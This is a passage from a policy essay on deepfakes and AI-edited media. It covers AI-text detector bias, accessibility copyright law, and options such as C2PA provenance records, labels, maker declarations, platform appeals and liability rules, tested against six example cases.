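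Those detectors are old, and newer research is more mixed. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) tested 13 freely available detectors on 135,389 texts by non-native writers, mostly academic manuscripts and application essays. It measured false alarms on the 104,752 texts from 2018 to 2022, nearly all of which predate ChatGPT. The rates ranged from 0.0% to 100.0%, partly because the researchers applied one cut-off to every detector. A detector that flags everything is useless for all writers, not just non-native ones. But even a rate of 0.2%, which one of the more accurate detectors achieved, would mean about 200 false accusations among those texts.

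Park and colleagues also compared each text with the version that a human editor had corrected. Editing cut the false alarm rate of one detector, MAGE, from 16.7% to 7.6%, but raised that of another, Fast-DetectGPT, from 25.2% to 31.6%. A writer who pays for help with English may therefore look more or less suspicious depending on which detector a journal uses. The researchers tested no commercial detectors, and because they had no comparison group of native speakers, they did not measure bias against second-language writers directly. One of them works for Wordvice, the editing company that supplied the texts.

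The evidence on disabled writers is thinner. Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, ran about 60,000 Reddit posts through a detector that OpenAI released in 2019. It flagged 1.9% of posts from forums for autistic people and 1.5% of posts from general forums. When they cut the longer posts to exactly 300 words, the gap widened, with rates of 1.7% and 1.2%. The difference is small but statistically significant, and the true difference may be larger because some people in the general forums are autistic too. However, Chambers and Kelley had to guess who was autistic from where people posted, and a 2019 detector is weak evidence about the products that schools buy now. They found no simple link between the style of the posts and the flags, so the cause is unknown.

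Detector companies dispute that the problem persists. Turnitin, which sells a detector to schools, reported in 2023 that it found a significant gap between native and non-native writers only in texts shorter than its 300-word minimum. Earp notes that Pangram, a newer service, reports near-perfect accuracy. Both companies have a commercial interest in these findings. Even an accurate detector has trouble with assisted writing because the text mixes human and AI writing. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025), a review, describes research in which detectors performed poorly on short segments, on text that often alternated between human and AI authorship, and on AI sentences that people had edited.

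Watermarks and style detectors therefore put different people at risk. A second-language writer who works unaided has good reason to prefer a watermark, because detecting it doesn't depend on how fluent or predictable the writing is. A writer who depends on AI for translation or dictation may be safer with a style detector, which might miss the AI's help.

### The legal right to make an accessible copy

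The main US ruling on accessible copies is Authors Guild v. HathiTrust (2014). Universities had pooled their scans of more than ten million books in a shared digital library. Most users could only search the scans for words, but readers with a certified disability that kept them from reading print could get the full text. The federal appeals court in New York held that this full-text access was fair use.

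The judges did not consider the accessible copies transformative, because blind readers use a book for the same purpose as everyone else. They relied instead on a 1976 congressional report, which gave a copy made for a blind person as an example of fair use, and on the small market for accessible editions, from which authors commonly forgo royalties. They also let the libraries keep page images as well as text, because some disabled readers can use enlarged pages, and plain text leaves out charts. Separately, section 121 of the Copyright Act lets qualified nonprofits and government agencies make accessible copies of published books and sheet music without permission.

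The Marrakesh Treaty, adopted in 2013, extends this approach internationally. Its members, which include the US and the EU, must let people make accessible copies of published texts for readers who are blind or have another disability that affects reading, such as dyslexia. They must also let organisations send those copies across borders. The copy must respect the integrity of the original and may contain only the changes needed to make it accessible. A manifest that listed the changes and named the original as an ingredient could help show that the converter had kept to this limit.

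Neither section 121 nor the treaty helps the volunteer much. The treaty covers text and its illustrations, including audiobooks, but not film, and it doesn't cover people whose only disability is deafness. In the US, the volunteer's captions would depend on fair use, where HathiTrust is a helpful comparison. EU law lets member states permit noncommercial uses that directly serve people with a disability but doesn't require them to, so whether the captions are allowed there depends on the country.

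Digital locks have a longer record of obstructing access. Some e-book publishers used them to disable the read-aloud function or shut out screen readers, and since 2003 exemptions to section 1201 have allowed people to bypass such locks. The current exemption requires that the publisher receive the book's normal price. A separate exemption, first granted in 2018, covers captions and audio description for films. Only accessibility services units at schools, colleges and universities can use it, and only when they cannot get a good enough accessible version at a fair price or in time. In 2021 the Librarian of Congress extended it beyond students to faculty and staff.

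A university disability office may decrypt a disc of a minister's press conference to caption it for a deaf student. A volunteer who decrypted the same disc to caption it for deaf viewers in general would probably be breaking the law, even if the captions themselves were fair use.

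## Which rules and designs separate deception from disclosed transformation?

A liar can simply decline to use a label or a signed record, so better disclosure does little against fraud. Its value is that honest people can show what they changed without losing viewers or reach. Rules that punish deception itself can reach the fraudster, though usually after the damage. Six cases can test the options:

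1. A fraudster clones the minister's voice and phones an official to have money moved.
2. The comedian posts her AI dub of the minister without a label.
3. The critic posts twelve seconds of the broadcaster's clip with a commentary.
4. The archive publishes a copy of the clip in a new format.
5. A volunteer adds a sign-language interpreter in a corner of the picture.
6. A stranger reposts the comedian's dub as real news, without her title or channel name.

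### Treat a missing record as no evidence

The simplest option is to draw no conclusion from missing credentials. C2PA recommends this to viewers in its harms assessment because some creators have good reasons not to use them. It adds that invalid credentials do not always mean someone tampered with the file.

A platform could put this into practice by showing nothing, but C2PA's user experience guidance gives two different recommendations for a file with a broken manifest. Suppose a camera signs a photo and the photographer lightly edits it in a program that does not support the standard. The edit makes the manifest's hard binding fail, so both recommendations apply. In one passage, C2PA suggests showing the camera's credentials with a warning that they "contain incomplete provenance". In another, it recommends hiding any manifest whose hard binding fails, or reporting a problem.

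Hiding the manifest is better for honest editors, because in the experiment by Feng and colleagues, the "incomplete" mark lowered trust even in posts with true claims. But hiding it also means that people who see a forgery get no warning.

Neutral treatment of unsigned media could also weaken the incentive to adopt credentials. Newsrooms would still have a reason to sign their clips, since a signature lets viewers confirm where a clip came from. A finance department can still refuse to transfer money on the basis of an unsigned video alone, since its staff can call the sender back on a known number.

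### Link the edit to its source, and name the change

An edit history that links to the source lets viewers judge a change. C2PA recommends presenting provenance information at four levels of detail. The first is a small icon showing that a record exists, and the second is a short summary of the signer, the date and any disclosure about AI. The third lists the edits and earlier files, and the fourth is a separate tool for investigators.

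In the critic's video, the record would name the broadcaster's clip, and a mark on the timeline could show where the excerpt begins and ends. C2PA also advises products to summarise the whole history, because earlier products summarised only the newest manifest. If the comedian added the AI voice in one program and trimmed the video in another, a summary of the newest manifest would mention only the trim.

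The list of actions in a C2PA manifest cannot be redacted later, so a comedian who wants to keep her methods private has to decide what to leave out before she exports the file. C2PA advises toolmakers to let creators omit their editing history, except for any use of generative AI, and accepts that minimal reporting may suit artistic work.

A label can show one fact from a file's provenance history to viewers who never open that history. C2PA criticises the label "Made with AI" for not distinguishing a generated picture from a lightly retouched one. It also discourages labels such as "AI-edited" unless they come with verifiable detail about what the AI did.

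The EU tested more specific labels with people in several member states for the Code of Practice published by the European Commission (2026). Participants noticed all the icons, but those with a clear word such as "modified" were significantly more noticeable and clearer. The EU therefore offers one icon for "AI generated" and another for "AI modified", and the Code encourages publishers to add what changed, such as a face. The Code gives no figures for the test, and its summary does not cover whether viewers enjoyed a labelled work less.

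"Modified" is still broad, since it covers both a blurred face and an invented speech. "Voice replaced" or "interpreter added" would be more informative. But software can identify only the operation, not its effect on the meaning, so "voice replaced" would apply equally to a faithful Spanish translation and the comedian's dub.

### Put the notice beside the work

The judge who struck down California's notice requirement for satire objected partly because the notice could fill the screen. A notice beside the picture avoids that problem. The EU's Code lets satirists who publish online put the label next to the frame, as long as viewers can see it without clicking. For a cinema or an exhibition, the label can go on a leaflet, a ticket or the packaging.

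The Code is less clear about credits. It lists closing credits as a possible place for the label, but it also requires disclosure no later than the viewer's first exposure to the deepfake. A comedian who put the notice only in the closing credits would therefore risk disclosing too late.

C2PA keeps its own icon off the picture because anyone can paste a copy into an image. A visible "AI" badge has the same weakness, so a propagandist could add one to genuine footage to discredit it. Young and colleagues suggest that software could compare a visible mark with the signed record and flag a mismatch.

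Partnership on AI's *Advancing Transparency of AI-Generated Media in the EU Code of Practice* proposes one standard icon that leads to further information and varies in prominence with content and setting. It also proposes a public collection of examples of how creative works have disclosed AI. These examples would help comedians more than another general principle, because neither the Act nor the Code specifies what a good satire notice looks like.

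Very few people click through to read details, as Meta's figures for its "AI info" label showed. The notice beside the work therefore has to state the main fact, such as "AI voice, invented speech", and the rest can go in the record.

### Let the maker declare a parody or an accessible version

Viewers need some information that only the maker has. A platform could let makers label a work at upload as "parody", "criticism", "archive copy" or "accessible version", and display the label next to the work.

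The display should show whose statement it is. C2PA advises products to separate what a device recorded from what a person typed, with wording such as "Entered by the creator". A viewer who reads "the maker describes this as parody" knows that nobody has checked the claim. The maker does not have to give a real name, and the safeguards for anonymous signers would also apply to declarations.

When a platform is unsure whether a post is deceptive, it should consider any declaration by the maker. If its software flags a realistic imitation of a politician that the maker has openly declared to be parody, a person could review the post before the platform reduces its reach. The declaration should not excuse a post that still deceives people.

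### Make platforms keep the record and hear appeals

A provenance record can inform later viewers only if it survives the upload. From 1 January 2027, the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.3.1* will require large platforms to let users inspect provenance data by showing it in their own interface, offering a download that still contains it, or linking to a page that displays it. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), the duty also covers large file-sharing services, mass messaging platforms and search engines, and each day of non-compliance is a separate violation.

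California's law protects data about the tool and "information related to content authenticity". It is unclear whether that phrase covers a comedian's declaration of parody, which may be the most useful line in her record. A platform could keep the declaration voluntarily. Young and colleagues also suggest that platforms explore adding new manifests when they change a file after upload. That would help with recompression, because the platform could sign the smaller copy and name the uploaded file as its source.

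The data will remain scarce for some time. According to an analysis for a California Assembly committee, makers of cameras and other recording devices must offer hidden marks only in devices they first produce for sale from 2028 onward.

Errors will still happen, so the people affected need a way to complain. C2PA (2024) warns that automated systems may misread provenance signals and recommends that a person check every fingerprint or watermark match. It also refers platforms to the Santa Clara Principles, civil society standards for explaining moderation decisions and hearing appeals.

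Part of this is already law in the EU. The Digital Services Act requires hosting services of every size to give reasons when they restrict a post's visibility under their rules. Platforms, except small ones, must also offer a free complaints process that isn't fully automated. If a larger platform stops recommending a European comedian's dub because it lacks a label, the comedian can have a person review the decision, whereas an American comedian depends on the platform's own policy.

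Review is most useful before the penalty or soon after it. A topical comedian cannot wait a week for a ruling, though an archive that has converted a newsreel can. Giving people a short time to add a missing label before reducing their reach would prevent most of these disputes.

### Punish deception that does harm

The fraudster breaks the law whether or not the call has a label. In a US civil fraud case, the victim must normally prove that the speaker knowingly made a false statement to get the victim to act, and that the victim relied on it and lost something. The archive and the volunteer clearly do not meet this test, and neither does the comedian unless she wants people to act on the invented speech.

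The Supreme Court applied similar reasoning to satire in Hustler v. Falwell (1988), which Calvert recommends to legislators drafting deepfake laws. *Hustler* had printed a mock advertisement in which the preacher Jerry Falwell recalled a drunken sexual encounter with his mother. A disclaimer in small print at the foot of the page marked it as not to be taken seriously. A jury found that nobody could reasonably have understood the advertisement as fact, but awarded Falwell damages for emotional distress. The justices overturned the award, holding that to recover such damages a public figure must show a false statement of fact, published with knowledge that it was false or with reckless disregard for whether it was true.

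In the Hawaii case, the state conceded that much of what its deepfake law restricted would also count as defamation, according to The Volokh Conspiracy.

Newer laws protect a person's voice and likeness, with exceptions for parody. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, was a response to AI clones of singers. It treats using someone's voice for comment, criticism, scholarship, satire or parody as fair use, to the extent that the First Amendment protects it. The exception depends on the purpose of the work, so a parodist does not need a label to qualify.

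A separate clause in the same Act protects films and similar works that portray real people as themselves, unless the work is "intended to create, and does create" a false impression that it is an authentic recording in which the person took part. This is a good model for rules on deception, because a claimant would have to show both that the work was meant to deceive and that it did.

New York gave disclosure a larger role in its law on digital replicas of dead performers. As first enacted in 2020, the law banned replicas in scripted works that were likely to make the public think the performer's heirs had authorised them, unless the credits and advertising carried a conspicuous notice. Parody and satire were exempt. The NO FAKES Act, a federal bill reintroduced in April 2025, would also exempt "bona fide" satire and parody. But it would let the person depicted send takedown notices to platforms,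 which could expose comedians to mistaken or hostile claims, as copyright notices do.

Likeness laws only partly serve to protect viewers from deception. A new song in a clone of Elvis Presley's voice may infringe his estate's rights in Tennessee even if its title says "AI cover" and it fools nobody. Because these laws mainly protect control over a voice, the parody exception is essential.

### How the options handle the six cases

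The table assumes that the four honest makers used ordinary software and that nobody signed their new files, except where the option involves a record. The first row shows the strict rule for comparison. The two outer columns show whether a rule catches the fraudster and the reposter, and the middle four show how it affects lawful work.

| Option | Cloned-voice scam | Unlabelled AI parody | Critic's excerpt | Archive's converted copy | Sign-language overlay | Parody reposted without context |
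| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Penalty for missing credentials | Missed | Burdened | Burdened | Burdened | Burdened | Caught, like any unsigned post |
| Missing credentials treated as neutral | Missed | No burden, but no help for fooled viewers | No burden | No burden | No burden | Missed |
| Edit history linked to the source | Missed | Light burden, reveals methods | Helped | Helped | Helped | Caught if the record survives |
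| Label naming the change | Missed | Some burden, viewers informed | No burden | No burden | No burden | Caught if the label survives |
| Notice beside the work | Missed | Light burden, viewers informed | No burden | No burden | No burden | Usually missed |
| Maker's declaration | Missed | Light burden, viewers informed | Helped if flagged | Helped if flagged | Helped if flagged | Caught if the platform copies it across |
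| Platform duty to keep records | Missed | No burden | No burden | No burden | No burden | Sometimes caught |
| Human review and appeal | Missed | Some delay | Helped if flagged | Helped if flagged | Helped if flagged | Caught after a report |
| Liability for intent, reliance and harm | Caught, often late | Little burden if viewers can tell | No burden | No burden | No burden | Caught if the reposter knew and did harm |

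The scam column is almost uniform because a phone call has no manifest or label and no platform moderates it. Even the strict penalty does not affect such a call. The official's best protection is to hang up and call the minister's office, which places no burden on parodists.

Every option except the strict penalty either helps the archive and the volunteer or does not affect them, so there is little reason to accept a rule that burdens them.

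In the comedian's case, anything that informs viewers who might be fooled also weakens the joke. The repost is even harder because the person responsible for the deception did not make the video, and several of the options work only if the maker's information stays with the copy.

Most of the gentler designs are also optional. C2PA's user experience guidance does not bind toolmakers. WITNESS, which leads C2PA's work on harms, has identified 38 possible harms but thinks it is too early to tell whether companies will prioritize the remedies. It also fears that companies could cite non-binding guidance as proof that they have addressed human rights concerns. The EU's Code offers a stronger incentive because the European Commission accepts it as a way to show compliance with the AI Act.

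### Deceivers who say they were joking

Anyone caught with a deceptive fake can claim it was satire or served some other good purpose. Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the fake Biden calls in New Hampshire, said he wanted to draw attention to the dangers of AI, but the people who answered the phone had no way of knowing that. In June 2025 a state jury acquitted him of voter suppression and impersonating a candidate. The jurors may not have accepted his explanation, since his lawyers also argued that the vote was not a genuine primary. Still, the acquittal shows that the outcome of a prosecution can be uncertain even when the deception is plain.

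A safer approach is to judge satire by what the audience could tell at the time. The EU reserves its lighter disclosure duty for satire that is evident to viewers. A platform could likewise count a declaration of parody only if viewers could see it when they first saw the post. Fraudsters would then gain nothing by adding the declaration after being caught, and making it openly from the start would give the fraud away.

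Some hoaxers will declare satire only where few people will see it, such as in the account profile. Posts appear in feeds without the profile, so the declaration has to be on the post itself. A reviewer could also check the account's history, since an account that posts invented quotations every week under headlines with no joke in them has a weak claim to be a comedy account.

Under this approach, deadpan satirists would have to choose between surprising their audience and getting the benefit of a declaration. That seems acceptable if the only consequence of not declaring is a platform's notice or a request for review. A missing declaration alone would not be an acceptable ground for prosecution, so legal liability should also require knowledge and harm.

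### Labels that fall off when people repost

A disclosure placed beside a work usually disappears when someone copies the work. The Susan Dell video lost its disclaimers within two weeks, and Musk's post of the Harris video left out the word "parody".

One design repeats the label within the video. Under the EU's Code, publishers of ordinary deepfakes should show it at the start and, where possible, at regular intervals, partly because people cut clips and take screenshots. If a 60-second video shows a label for the first three seconds of every 15, any continuous clip longer than 12 seconds will include at least part of a label, but a clip of 12 seconds or less can miss it entirely. Satire is exempt from this part of the Code, to protect the joke, so the deepfakes that people are perhaps most likely to clip and share have the weakest protection when clipped.

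Hidden marks can make up for some of this. Companies that sign the providers' section of the Code must make their marking systems withstand compression, cropping, screenshots and filming a screen, as far as is technically feasible. By 2 February 2027, they must also adopt a way for their detection tools to work together. A platform that found the mark in a repost could tell viewers that AI made the voice, even if the reposter removed every visible notice.

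The mark would not show that the original was a parody. To show that, the platform would have to match the copy to the comedian's post and carry over her declaration, with a person checking uncertain matches. Fingerprints are not well suited to this because C2PA advises products to accept only nearly identical matches, to prevent fingerprints from becoming a general search tool. A short clip from her video would probably not qualify.

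When all of these measures fail, the reposter should be responsible, not the comedian who made the parody. Someone who copies a labelled parody and adds "this isn't AI" has made a new false statement, and the law can treat it as one. Someone who was fooled and shared it in good faith should be corrected but not penalized.

### Rules that act late

Liability that depends on harm often comes long after the deception. The rapper Megan Thee Stallion sued an online commentator in October 2024 over a campaign that included promoting a sexual deepfake of her, and the jury reached a verdict in December 2025. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) reports an award of $75,000 for defamation, promotion of an altered sexual depiction, and emotional distress. The judge refused a broader order against future speech because it would have been a prior restraint, a ban on speech not yet shown to be unlawful.

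Some rules can apply before anyone suffers a loss. US federal prosecutors can charge wire fraud once someone uses a phone call or the internet to further a scheme to defraud, even if the intended victim never pays. The narrower election laws suggested in Kohls would also allow a quick response to false statements about voting, because officials can check a polling date in minutes.

Faster removal suits some material better than others. Since May 2026, the federal TAKE IT DOWN Act has required platforms to remove non-consensual intimate images, including AI-made ones, within 48 hours of a valid request. The Act gives uploaders no procedure for objecting, which may be tolerable for intimate images because they rarely count as political comment. A satirical video of a minister, however, could be relevant for only 48 hours, and the minister's staff would have every reason to request its removal.

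For political material, a platform could leave the video up while a person reviews it, and show a notice such as "the minister's office says this recording is fake". The notice would reach viewers within hours and would harm the comedian much less than removal would. But politicians can deny real recordings, so the notice has to name who made the denial and must not present it as a finding. These measures would not reliably stop a convincing fake that appears the night before an election.
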